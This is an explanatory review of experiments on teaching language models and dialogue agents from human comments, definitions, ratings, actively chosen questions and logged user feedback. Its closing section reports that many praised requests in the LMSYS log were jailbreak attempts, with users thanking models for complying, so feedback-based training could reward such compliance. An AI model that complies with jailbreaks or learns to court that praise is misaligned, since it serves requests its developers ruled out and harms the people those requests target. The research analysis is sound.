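Human teachers reply in their own words rather than in templates, and each reply takes them time. The main experiments with them date from 2016 to 2024. Most used learners far weaker than today's models, so their observations about teachers remain more useful than the learners' scores.

### Comments from crowdworkers

Li and colleagues moved their film-question network from the simulator to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Crowdworkers wrote questions in their own words. After training on 1,000 of these with the right answers supplied, the network correctly answered 33.3% of about 8,000 test questions. It then answered 10,000 more questions, and crowdworkers wrote a short comment on each answer. For instance, when the network gave a person's name as a film's genre, the crowdworker reminded it that the question had asked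 for a genre.

Li and colleagues then trained the network both to predict these comments (forward prediction) and to imitate the 1,000 labelled answers. Accuracy rose to 43.1% without any numerical rewards. Training it only to predict the comments gave 35.8%, while rewarding every right answer and ignoring the comments gave 37.5%.

They also taught the same network in other ways, which makes it possible to put a price on a comment.

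| Training beyond the first 1,000 labelled questions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 33.3 |
| Scripted "right" or "wrong" on 10,000 answers | 38.2 |
| Human comments on 10,000 answers | 43.1 |
| Scripted comments that correct every mistake in 10,000 answers | 47.3 |
| 4,000 more labelled questions | 42.9 |
| 9,000 more labelled questions | 47.6 |
| 59,000 more labelled questions | 59.9 |

The 10,000 human comments helped the network about as much as 4,000 labels. They helped less than scripted corrections, probably because many of them left out the right answer. One teacher, for example, wrote only that there were many options and the network's answer was not among them. The comments' varied wording must also have made them harder to learn from.

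Li and colleagues showed the teachers the correct answers, so the teachers didn't need to know anything about films. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when teachers don't know the answers. It also doesn't show that conversation saves data, since a developer who can give teachers 10,000 answers could train on those answers directly and do better. The instructions warned the crowdworkers that they would not be paid if they copied or overused responses, a pressure ordinary users don't feel.

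### A language taught from nothing

A different line of work started with programs that had not yet learned any words. Wang, Liang and Manning (2016), in *Learning Language Games through Interaction*, paid 100 crowdworkers three dollars each to play a game with coloured blocks. The player sees the blocks and a goal arrangement. The computer can add and remove blocks but isn't given the goal. The player types an instruction in any language, and the computer lists the results it could produce, with its best guess first. The player scrolls to the intended result and picks it, which is the only feedback the computer gets. The computer then strengthens the links between the words in the instruction and the parts of the chosen action.

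The computer starts with no vocabulary but has a fixed set of concepts: adding, removing, four colours, leftmost, rightmost, "all" and "not". It only has to match words to these concepts, a kind of word learning that requires little information by Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate.

Each game had 50 tasks and lasted about an hour, during which the teacher gave about 89 instructions. The table gives the percentage of instructions for which the computer's first guess was right, including the first instruction, when it could only guess.

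| Learner | Ten best players | All 100 players |
|---|---|---|
| Memorises whole instructions | 25.4 | 17.6 |
| Learns from words and phrases | 48.6 | 33.3 |
| Also reasons about the player | 52.8 | 33.8 |

The "best" players are those who had to scroll least, so we would expect the computer to guess well for them. The comparison between learners is more informative. Breaking instructions into words roughly doubled accuracy, because a learner that learns "red" from one instruction can use it in the next.

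To illustrate the last row, suppose a player types "remove red" and picks the result without the red blocks. The computer associates both words with that action. If the player then types "remove cyan", the computer recognises "remove" and gives the red action a probability of 0.6, the cyan action 0.2 and everything else 0.2. A child would do better, since children tend to assume that a new word means something new.

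To get the same effect, the program calculates how a sensible player would have phrased a request for each action. Its probabilities for the red action were 0.8 given "remove red" and 0.6 given "remove cyan", so a player who wanted the red blocks gone would have typed "remove cyan" with a probability of 0.6/(0.8 + 0.6), or 0.43. For the cyan action the two figures were 0.1 and 0.2, so "remove cyan" is the more likely phrase, with a probability of 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. The remaining actions also get 0.67. Rescaling 0.43, 0.67 and 0.67 to add up to 1 gives 0.24 for red, 0.38 for cyan and 0.38 for the rest. The red action drops from first place to last, although the program still rates cyan no higher than actions it has never seen.

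This reasoning raised the computer's accuracy by about four points for the ten best players but made almost no difference across all 100. It assumes that the teacher chooses words consistently, and it could lower accuracy for players who didn't.

Many players were poor teachers. Twenty-two never taught a real language, and finished by typing single letters or "how are you" and scrolling until they found the right result. The others mostly adapted to the computer. One shortened "Remove the red ones" to "Remove red", and others settled on a single verb or stopped using "the". One player taught the computer Polish and five made up their own notation, and both approaches could work well. Players who described positions by row and column did badly because the computer had no concept of a row.

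### Teaching by definition

Picking from a list is impractical when there are too many possible results. With ten colours, a box of 3 × 3 × 4 blocks has 10³⁶ possible arrangements. Wang, Ginn and colleagues (2017), in *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning*, therefore let people define new phrases using existing ones. Their system, Voxelurn, builds three-dimensional structures and starts with a small programming language. When it can't interpret what a user types, it prompts the user for a definition.

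Suppose a user types "add red top times 3" and defines it as "repeat 3 [add red top]". Voxelurn already understands the definition completely. It looks for pieces of the new phrase that it also understands and that recur in the definition, and finds "red", "top" and "3". It replaces each piece with a slot of the same type and stores a general rule:

"add [colour] [direction] times [number]" means "repeat [number] [add [colour] [direction]]".

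From this one definition, the agent can carry out "add blue left times 5". It can also replace all of "add red top", which is a complete action, with a placeholder. This gives a second rule, in which "[action] times [number]" means repeating the action, so the agent can also carry out "move left times 4".

Replacing the largest piece with a slot is sometimes a mistake. Suppose "add red left and here" means "add red left; add red". If the slot replaces all of "add red left", then "add blue left and here" will produce a blue block followed by a red one. Only the colour and the direction are safe slots here. Voxelurn chooses between possible rules using scores learned from users' choices, so a rule that keeps giving unwanted results becomes less likely to be chosen.

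Definitions can also build on each other. One user defined "add palm tree" as making a brown trunk of height 3, moving to the top of the tree and adding leaves. The user then defined each of those steps, and so on until everything was defined in terms of the original language.

Seventy crowdworkers qualified by copying a structure using the original language, and 42 of them went on to build whatever they liked. Over three days they made 230 structures and wrote 2,495 definitions. The system began with fewer than 100 grammar rules and derived 2,817 more. Of the instructions that users accepted, 72.9% relied on language that users had taught, rising to 85.9% among the last 10,000. These results show that people will teach a system and then use what they and others have taught it, at least when prizes and bonuses reward them for doing so. The experiment didn't test a rival teaching method, so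 it can't show whether definitions are more efficient than labelled examples.

All the users taught the same copy of Voxelurn, so a bad definition from one of them could affect everyone. Wang and colleagues locked the original language because they had found that when users could redefine it, a word like "red" soon acquired many meanings. The system also learned how reliable each author's definitions were. It gave the lowest rating to a user who had defined many short, single-word phrases.

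The objects people taught were usually fixed. *Neural Abstructions* (2021), a later project on teaching an agent in the game Minecraft, calls the approach "very brittle" because users can't say how the members of a category may vary. The project lets users define a family of trees instead of one tree.

### Booking agents and their absent teachers

Researchers have also tried using teachers to train *task-oriented* agents, which do jobs such as booking cinema tickets. Three relevant papers describe human teaching, but none reports complete lessons given by people.

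Liu, Tür and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback*, start from the problem that finished conversations seldom include the situations an agent's own mistakes create, so an agent trained on them tends to follow one misunderstanding with another. Their agent tracks what the user wants, such as the film, date and number of tickets. It got every detail right 84.6% of the time on recorded dialogues, but only 50.5% of the time in live exchanges with unfamiliar phrasing.

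In one method, the agent holds conversations by itself and an expert corrects its record after each turn. The agent then trains again with the corrected conversations added to its data. After 500 corrected conversations, the record was right 67.5% of the time. Because such corrections are expensive, the agent then switches to reinforcement learning, with a single reward at the end of each successful booking. An agent trained only with rewards from the start made almost no progress in 10,000 dialogues.

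A program played the user in both stages. People took part only at the end, when crowdworkers read 100 dialogues from each version and rated every turn from 1 to 5. The average rating rose from 3.99 to 4.38 after the corrections and to 4.60 after the rewards. So human readers preferred the taught agent, but the experiment did not test how well people would correct it.

In *On-line Dialogue Policy Learning with Companion Teaching*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2017) imagine a support worker who sits beside a new agent and replaces bad replies before the customer receives them. A second model learns to predict what the worker would have done and continues to reward the agent after the worker leaves. In the experiment, the "human teacher" was a trained program that succeeded in only 78% of its own dialogues. Even so, with 1,500 turns of its help, the agent reached a success rate of nearly 70%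 after 500 dialogues, 22.4% higher than without a teacher.

Ping, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Teaching for Conversational AI*, designed a teachable assistant at Amazon. If a user says "set an alarm for my baseball practice", the assistant asks when the practice is and stores the answer for next time. The design allows for teachers who ramble ("yeah i mean red color or may be just orange would do"), give half an answer or change the subject to the weather. Crowdworkers wrote examples of such replies, and the best model picked out the definition with a score of 96 out of 100, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Spotting the unfamiliar phrase was harder, and a model that had not trained on such personal phrases scored 55 on a public test. Ping and colleagues tested these parts separately, so it is unclear how often a whole lesson would succeed.

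### Conversation against labelled articles

In *Towards Teachable Conversational Agents*, Chhibber and Law (2021) compared teaching by people with ordinary training. Sixty crowdworkers each taught their own agent to sort news articles into world, sport, business, and science and technology. A lesson covered 20 articles and took 20 to 30 minutes. The agent asked which words in an article were most and least relevant to its category, and which words from outside the article would also describe it. To sort a new article, the agent compared the article's words with those it had been taught, using a ready-made model of word similarity.

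The agents started at a score of about 0.20, slightly worse than guessing among four categories. They finished at 0.48 on average, with scores ranging from 0.10 for the worst teachers to about 0.70 for the best. The same kind of classifier scored 0.89 after training on 120,000 labelled articles, but the agents received far less teaching. The decisive comparison would be with a classifier trained on just 20 labelled articles, which is missing.

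Chhibber and Law then added the taught words to the fully trained classifier. The best teacher raised its score from 0.890 to 0.901, and the worst lowered it to 0.872. Combining the words from all 60 teachers gave 0.884, slightly below the score with no teacher. The best teacher's gain is probably overstated, since Chhibber and Law identified that person by the results. Unlike Voxelurn, this classifier had no way of discounting poor teachers, and there were apparently enough of them to outweigh the good ones.

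Agents did better when their teachers talked to them more and tested them more often, and worse when teachers supplied many words from outside the articles. The number of words taught didn't predict success. Frequent testing may help because it reveals what the agent has misunderstood, but it may also be that conscientious people both test more and teach better.

### A hundred critiques

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) used only 100 written critiques, apparently their own, to teach a pretrained model to summarise Reddit posts.

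A version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that already followed instructions wrote a summary of each post. A person wrote down what was wrong with it, and the model used this critique to write 20 revisions. A separate program then selected the revision whose meaning was closest to the critique, on the theory that a critique often describes what a better summary would contain. Scheurer and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 selected revisions. This changed the model's weights, so it needed no critique to summarise new posts.

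On 100 new posts, judges preferred summaries from the model that had learned from critiques to human ones 51% of the time. For a model fine-tuned on the original, uncorrected summaries, the figure was 44%. When the judges compared the two models directly, they preferred the one that had learned from critiques 57% of the time. With a standard error of five points, that is only weak evidence that the critiques helped the final model.

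The revisions themselves provide stronger evidence. They incorporated points from the critique 72% of the time, compared with 15% when the model revised its summary without seeing the critique. Judges also preferred the selected revisions to the originals 67% of the time. Only the largest models of the day could use critiques this way. When asked to delete particular words from a sentence, GPT-3 with 175 billion weights got the result exactly right 38.5% of the time, while every smaller version scored below 9%.

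*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) also trained models to beat the human summaries from Reddit, using more than 64,000 comparisons between summaries. These 100 critiques represent far less than a 640-fold reduction in human feedback, because the model that wrote and revised the summaries for Scheurer and colleagues had itself been trained on a great deal of it. The human summaries were also a modest standard, because they were the ones Reddit users had attached to their own posts.

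### Robots that people teach by chat

The most informative experiment with ordinary people and a pretrained model comes from Google DeepMind's *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024). Non-experts taught 78 tasks to five kinds of robot by typing messages, which the language model PaLM 2 turned into code for the robot. After each message, the user watched the result, usually in a simulation, and typed a correction or the next step. Users also rated each response as good or bad and decided at the end of a session whether the robot had learned the task. Successful sessions lasted two or three turns on average, and failed ones five or six.

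In those sessions the model learned only in context. Liang and colleagues then fine-tuned its weights on the recorded sessions, training it to predict the rest of a session, including what the person will probably say next and whether the session will end in success. To respond to a new user, the fine-tuned model generates several possible continuations of the conversation, picks the one that reaches success soonest and carries out its first step. It repeats this process after each real reply from the person.

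On tasks outside the model's training, people's success rate in teaching it rose by 26.9%, and the average number of corrections fell from 2.4 to 1.9. On robots the model had never controlled, success rose by 31.5%. The users didn't know which version they were teaching, and further tests suggested that the gains came from changes in the model rather than from better teaching. Fine-tuning beat a system that stored and retrieved summaries of earlier feedback, which suggests that this kind of lesson is better kept in the model's weights.

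Some people taught much better than others, so Liang and colleagues took the users with the best results and relabelled all their sessions as "top-user". When the model later plans a conversation, it treats every user as this top user. The best users had taught only 14% of the tasks, but the relabelling improved results for all users across all tasks, and by 10.5% on the unfamiliar ones.

Human lessons changed the model's weights in a way that helped other people with other tasks, which supports the case for learning after deployment. But the improvement was modest, at half a correction fewer per task. The developers also collected all the sessions before retraining, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could be retrained on new sessions every night for a year without losing older skills.

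In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), participants who know the solution to a brain teaser read a student's reasoning one step at a time and can stop the student at any point to type a message. The timing of help is therefore part of the experiment, whereas Li and colleagues' teachers had to comment on every answer.

*Interview with Minji Park* (Smith, 2026) describes a system in which a person corrects an assistant's stored facts directly. The test used 44 benchmark conversations in which a user gives a piece of information and later replaces it. Deleting the old information from the prompt and retracting it from the stored state worked equally well at first. By the next turn, the old information had come back in 31 of the 44 conversations after deletion and in none after retraction. Park, a doctoral student, points out that no live users have tried the system yet and that people make mistakes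 too.

### What a lesson costs, and how people give it

An instruction in the block game took about 40 seconds, including scrolling, and cost about three cents. A turn with a DeepMind robot took 56 seconds, and the user spent most of that time watching the robot. At the $12 an hour that *AI Assistants Overassist* paid, that turn would cost 19 cents.

Good written criticism costs more. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) used experienced annotators and a training set of 5,000 posts, and spent $40,000 on data collection and evaluation. That is $8 per training post, but it includes human-written summaries and the evaluations, so each critique must have cost less. At that price, any company that trains large models could afford a few thousand critiques, but not the hundreds of thousands of lessons that an untrained network needed to learn simple instructions in BabyAI.

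These figures come from unusually willing teachers. *AI Assistants Overassist* accepted only people who had taken part in at least 300 earlier studies and had a 98% approval rate, and people building structures in Voxelurn had to pass a test first. When Wang, Liang and Manning accepted everyone, a fifth of the participants taught nothing. The lessons were also short, typically between 15 minutes and an hour, so they provide little evidence about how patience or accuracy changes over months.

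Chhibber and Law cite earlier research in which human teachers rarely chose the best sequence of examples for a machine, because they taught it as they would teach another person. Simple advice on which example to show next can help them.

Demonstrations have a similar problem. *Don't Copy the Teacher* (Min, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) studied recordings in which one person tells another how to do household tasks in a simulated home. In about a quarter of the demonstrations, the actions didn't match the conversation. In 27% of the training demonstrations, people did something and immediately undid it, most often by putting an object down and picking it up again. They may have been confused, bored or curious.

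A model trained to imitate these actions step by step learned to make the same kind of pointless moves, and made them more often than the people did, in 46–48% of the test tasks compared with about 30%. Another model, which used the conversation to work out the goal and then planned its own actions, never made them. When the models had to do the whole job from the conversation, the planning model completed only 2.9% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms, but the imitating model completed just 0.5%.

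## Experiments in which the learner chooses what to ask

An assistant looking for a spending limit can always ask about the middle of the remaining range, but most of what an assistant has to learn does not lie on a numerical range. A learner therefore usually scores a list of candidate questions and asks the one with the highest score.

### Three rules for choosing a question

The simplest rule is to ask the question whose answer the model is least certain about. Among yes-or-no questions, this is the one for which the model's probability of "yes" is closest to 50%. Another rule is to train several models on the same data from different random starting weights, then ask the question on which their answers differ most. A third is to ask the question whose answer would change the model most.

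One measure of disagreement is the variance of the models' predictions. If M models give question q the probabilities p₁ to p_M of a "yes", and p̄ is the average, then

D(q) = [(p₁ − p̄)² + … + (p_M − p̄)²] / M.

Suppose the expense assistant consists of four models and can ask one of three questions. It can ask whether a $950 hotel bill needs a signature, whether a conference deposit counts as travel, or whether the accounts department will check tomorrow's taxi claim. The department checks half of all claims, chosen at random. The probabilities below are invented.

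| Question | Four models' probability of "yes" | Average | Uncertainty (bits) | Disagreement | Expected change (claims) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel bill | 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.001 | 30 |
| Taxi claim | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Conference deposit | 0.90, 0.90, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.095 | 22 |

The last column is the number of past claims the assistant can expect to judge differently after hearing the answer. For the deposit, a "yes" would change 10 verdicts and a "no" would change 40, so the expected change is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 22. For the hotel bill, a "yes" would change nothing, but a "no" would mean the assistant had the limit badly wrong and would change 600 verdicts, so the expected change is 0.05 × 600 = 30.

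The uncertainty rule selects the taxi claim, but the models already have the right probability for it, so the answer would not improve them. The disagreement rule avoids this mistake and selects the conference deposit. The third rule selects the hotel bill, where a surprise is unlikely but would matter a great deal. This rule takes the most computation because the program has to work out the effect of every possible answer to every candidate question.

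### Asking for help with film questions

The Facebook group that taught networks to answer film questions also let them ask for help. In *Learning Through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) studied three situations where a network might need it. When the teacher's question contained unfamiliar misspellings, the network could ask for clarification. When it had all the facts but might not find the right one, it could ask which fact was relevant. When facts were missing from its store, it could ask for the answer. The teacher then gave it, went through five unrelated questions and asked the original question again.

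The table gives the percentage of right answers for networks that never asked questions, in training or in the test, and for networks that always asked in both. The teacher was scripted, and each figure is the best of ten runs.

| Trouble | What the network asked | Never asked | Always asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt question | "What do you mean?" | 75.4 | 88.9 |
| Misspelt question | Whether the teacher meant a particular question | 74.2 | 80.7 |
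| Relevant fact hard to find | Which fact was relevant | 88.3 | 98.5 |
| Relevant fact hard to find | Whether a particular fact was relevant | 88.8 | 98.7 |
| Person or film in the question unknown | The answer | under 1 | 63.9 |
| Answer unknown | The answer | under 1 | 88.5 |
| Type of relation unknown (such as "starred in") | The answer | 24.1 | 89.3 |
| Fact linking question and answer missing | The answer | 33.9 | 88.4 |
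| All of these unknown | The answer | under 1 | 90.8 |

The gains are huge in the lower rows, but there the teacher had already given the answer, so those rows mainly test whether the network can find it again after a digression. The upper rows, where the gain was 6 to 14 points, are a better guide to the value of a good question.

Networks could also come to depend on help. A network that had always asked "What do you mean?" in training scored 64.0% when it could not ask in the test, below the 75.4% of a network that had never asked. Training on a mixture of both kinds of dialogue largely solved this: the network scored 75.1% when it couldn't ask and 84.6% when it could.

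When crowdworkers were the teachers, asking whether a fact was relevant raised the learner's accuracy from 71% to 77%, and asking for a missing fact raised it from 31% to 80%.

### When a question is worth its cost

If questions are free, a learner should always ask, but people soon tire of an agent that does. Li and colleagues therefore charged the network a cost c, between 0 and 2, for each question. A right final answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. If asking raises the chance of a right answer from q to q′, it changes the expected reward by

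2(q′ − q) − c,

so a question is worth asking only when c is less than 2(q′ − q). Judging by the scores in the table, checking the meaning of a misspelt question is worth a cost of up to about 0.13. Asking for an unknown answer is worth up to about 1.77.

The network didn't calculate any of this or use any of the three rules. A separate part of the network read the question and the available facts and output a probability of asking. Reinforcement learning then made asking more likely in situations where it had led to higher rewards. Training worked better when the network learned to answer before learning when to ask.

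Networks that received correctly spelt questions did not ask for clarification, while those that always received misspelt ones asked every time when the penalty for asking was low. As the penalty rose, they asked less and their accuracy fell. The network learned when to ask but had little choice about what to ask, because each task allowed only one kind of question and at most one per dialogue. Larger models later learned when to ask through question priming.

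### Asking for a rating only when unsure

In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) at Cambridge applied the uncertainty rule to the question of whether a customer got what they wanted. They trained a telephone system that told callers about some 150 restaurants and other venues. It learned by reinforcement learning, earning 20 points for a successful call and losing one for each turn. Somebody had to say whether each call had succeeded, and real users often don't want to prolong a call to do so.

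A second model learned to predict the caller's verdict from a numerical summary of the call. It produced a score μ and a variance σ², which was large for calls unlike any it had seen before. It turned these into a probability of success,

p = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The variance pulls p towards 50%. A score of 1.5 gives a 93% probability of success if the variance is zero, but only 77% if the variance is 3. After an initial period in which it asked more often, the system requested a rating only when p was between 15% and 85%. Otherwise it treated the prediction as if it were the caller's verdict.

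Over three training runs of 850 calls each, the system requested 454 ratings instead of 2,550, or 82% fewer. It also ended up performing slightly better, with callers reporting success 90.9% of the time in the last 350 calls of each run, compared with 87.1% for a system that requested a rating after every call and treated every rating as correct. Su and colleagues attribute the difference to careless ratings, which the predictor allowed for. The callers were crowdworkers with assigned tasks, and some reported success after forgetting to ask for, say, the address.

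Among the calls the predictor judged without asking, it recognised only about half of the 204 that callers considered failures, so the system earned a reward for roughly a hundred bad calls. This did little harm because failures were rare. On a harder task, where half of the calls fail, missing half of the failures could be serious.

### Choosing which answers people compare

Developers of large models often show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, instead of collecting scores. They then train a model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. The two answers are usually random samples from the agent, so many pairs hardly differ.

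*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways of picking two answers from the 100 that Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote for each prompt. The reward model contained ten small networks, so their disagreement could be measured. One method, *infomax*, picked the pair with the highest variance across the networks' predictions, much like the formula above. Another, *double Thompson sampling*, chose one of the ten networks at random and took the answer it scored highest, then repeated this with another random draw, so that each answer had some chance of being the best.

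Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 comparisons to match what random pairs achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept refining its estimates of answers that were already known to be poor.

The same group reported a similar saving two years later with a larger model, the nine-billion-weight Gemma. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the method selected the pair on which 100 small networks disagreed most. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

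With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched ordinary training on 200,000. Earlier methods had reported savings of two to five times on a narrower range of prompts. Part of the tenfold saving comes from updating the model after every 64 comparisons, whereas ordinary training collected all of them first. Updating continuously produced a large improvement even with random pairs. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons by extending the fitted curves far beyond their data.

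In both experiments, a larger Gemini model trained on earlier human choices compared the answers in place of people. Its ratings in the 2024 experiment were realistically inconsistent, with the same verdict on a repeated question only about 62% of the time. But the simulation left out boredom and the fact that people find some comparisons harder to read than others.

### Easy contrasts or close calls

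A question that helps find the best answer may be poor for training the agent. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 30 open models and had a large model judge the selected pairs. They used the results to fine-tune one model with eight billion weights and, separately, to train a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points. The fine-tuning column averages four tests of mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general helpfulness.

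| How the program picked the pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison (infomax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two likely best answers (double Thompson sampling) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| A likely best and a likely worst answer | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Widest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Answers from a large and a small Qwen model, no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

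Double Thompson sampling did worse than random choice on both measures. It found good answers but compared them with each other, and the model had little to learn from the difference. The two new rules pair a good answer with a bad one. With either rule, fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs beat fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs.

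The method in the last row asked no questions and assumed that the larger model's answer was better. It produced the best fine-tuned model, which complicates the case for asking better questions. However, the reward model was poor, and the advantage largely disappeared with two other training methods.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that near-ties are the most informative pairs because they are the most ambiguous. Both views may be right for different purposes. A reward model needs to see near-ties to rank two good answers correctly. Dwaracherla's agent did this kind of ranking when it picked the best of 100 answers, which may be why double Thompson sampling worked so well there. A model that is learning to write probably gains more from a clear contrast. Near-ties are also harder to use with human raters, whose verdicts on them may be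 little better than chance.

### Why a classifier is an easier case

In August 2025, Google reported cutting the training set for a classifier from about 100,000 examples to fewer than 500 with the help of expert labels. The smaller set would be cheaper to label even if each expert label cost a hundred times as much as an ordinary one.

However, a classifier has only a few possible outputs. Once it handles the obvious cases, the useful questions are about cases near the boundary between two labels, and an expert can usually settle each with one word. A dialogue agent can answer a prompt in countless ways, several of them good, and judging two answers gives little information about a third. Its next reply also depends on what the user has said so far. The figure of 500 is therefore a poor guide to how many questions a dialogue agent would need.

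### When random choice does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random choice on four pretrained models with up to seven billion weights. The active method first picked the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs of answers with the widest gap in estimated quality. It had no consistent advantage over random choice. When GPT-5-mini judged which answers were less harmful, random choice did better on all three models tested. One of them beat its starting version 85% of the time after training with random choice and 66% of the time after training with active choice.

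With weaker judges, the smallest Gemma model sometimes collapsed after random choice, losing much of its general ability. Active choice did prevent this. In one collapse, the model gave empty replies to every test prompt, yet the judge preferred it to the original more than 70% of the time. Win rates awarded by a model are therefore weak evidence throughout this line of research unless another test supports them.

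Looking for wide gaps worked for Melikidze and colleagues but not for Oh and colleagues. A likely reason is that Melikidze and colleagues drew on 30 models of very different quality, whereas Oh and colleagues chose among answers from a single model, which probably differed much less. Oh and colleagues add that pretrained models need only light steering, so almost any sample of the models' own answers is informative enough.

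Active learning can also fail because of outliers. A model may stay uncertain about a garbled message or an unanswerable question no matter how many similar ones it sees. Asking about such examples uses up the limited number of questions without improving the model.

Poor confidence estimates cause the opposite problem, because a model that is confidently wrong does not ask the questions that would correct it. Dwaracherla and colleagues tracked predictions about two answers to one prompt. The simulated rater preferred the first answer 57.5% of the time, but a method that used a single reward model, with no measure of its uncertainty, still favoured the second after 40,000 comparisons. The reward model with ten networks also favoured the second at times, but its margin of error always included the correct preference, and it eventually favoured the first.

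Finally, the chosen data may suit only the model that chose it. A developer who later replaces that model is left with labels selected to fill gaps that the new model may not have. A random sample is less efficient for any one model but doesn't go out of date in this way.

### The person who has to answer

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the most informative questions can be hard for people to answer, and that someone taking part live may not want to wait while a program works out what to ask. In the experiments of Oh and colleagues, one round of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with active choice and 9 seconds with random choice. A company could prepare questions for paid annotators overnight, but a user in the middle of a conversation would probably leave before the next question was ready.

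The burden would be heaviest for a model that learns from one person. *Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) proposes personal models that imitate a single user's values, preferences and personality, and so act as that user would want. They would keep updating their weights during use and would ask the user about what they had not yet learned. Teaching a separate model for each user would also avoid letting strangers train weights that everybody shares.

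Gwern rates the idea as only "possible". At 30 seconds each, the 20,000 comparisons that Gemma needed would take one person about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work. A personal model would have to learn general good behaviour from other people first and ask its user only about things on which people differ. Each Cambridge system requested about 150 ratings, which is more realistic for one person, but the ratings covered only one simple question about restaurant calls.

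## Studies of recorded conversations with users

People often correct an assistant without being asked, because they still want a usable answer. A developer who could train on these corrections would not have to interrupt users with questions or pay for ratings. Published research on this idea relies on logs of real conversations, and most of it uses the same two collections.

### The two logs

WildChat contains over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Its creators gave users free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to share their conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 different models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) says the LMSYS conversations come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and rank them.

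Many people in the LMSYS log were testing the models. Their conversations are shorter and contain more odd or ill-defined requests, while WildChat is closer to everyday use. Both logs contain conversations with older models. The WildChat answers come from 2023 versions of GPT, and more than half of the LMSYS conversations are with Vicuna-13B, a small open model from the same year.

### Five kinds of reaction

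Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend sorted users' reactions into five types in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024). One author read 300 LMSYS conversations, excluded those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223.

| Reaction | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted…" | 37 |
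| Request for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Complaint with a correction | "No, I wanted you to…" | 18 |
| Complaint without a correction | "You're wrong." | 13 |
| Praise | "Thank you" | 9 |

Weston's scripted teacher could say "No, the answer is kitchen" after every mistake. Real users gave similar corrections in only 18 of the 101 cases, though a rephrased request also gives some idea of what they wanted. Praise is rare, probably because users may get a better answer by correcting the agent but not by thanking it.

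It can be hard to tell whether a user's message is feedback. In one conversation, a model offered to explain how it worked, and the user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The user could have been complaining about a missing detail or just asking the next question. When a second person labelled 68 of the conversations, the two labellers agreed on what counted as feedback with a *kappa* of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

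Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had a language model search the whole log for feedback. In the conversations they had already labelled, it marked 134 passages, 58 of them correctly, and missed another 43 pieces of feedback. In the full log it marked about 174,000 passages. At the same error rate, about 75,000 of them would be correct.

They also fine-tuned three small models on 8,448 answers that users had praised. An annotator preferred the fine-tuned models' answers to the original models' 69–82% of the time. But the original models had only been pretrained, and almost any set of reasonable chat answers would improve such a model, so the result doesn't show that praised answers are especially good.

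### How much feedback there is

Liu and colleagues labelled whole conversations instead of picking out clear cases, and found far more feedback. In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS, the figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort WildChat messages and got a lower figure. Of all user messages, 26.5% were renewed attempts with some feedback, 40% were new requests, and 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn, however, feedback accounted for 83% of messages.

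The share is high in later turns partly because long conversations come disproportionately from people who are still trying to get something fixed. The average WildChat conversation has 2.5 turns. Someone who gets a good answer usually leaves, as does someone who gives up, and the log looks the same in both cases. Developers therefore can't treat silence as approval or infer from the number of complaints how often the model fails.

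### The trouble with praise

The obvious way to use this material is to train a model towards answers that users praised and away from those they complained about. Liu and colleagues looked at the requests that came before each kind of reaction. In LMSYS, requests that led to praise scored 0.18 on a measure of how specific, complex and realistic a request is, compared with 0.31 for random requests. Many of the requests that led to praise were attempts at *jailbreaking*, or talking a model into something its developers trained it to refuse, and users praised the model for complying.

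In WildChat, by contrast, requests that led to praise scored slightly above average in quality, mainly because so many involved creative writing. But in both logs, these requests were slightly more toxic than others. A developer who treats every "thank you" as a reward will therefore sometimes reward a model for helping with things it should have refused.

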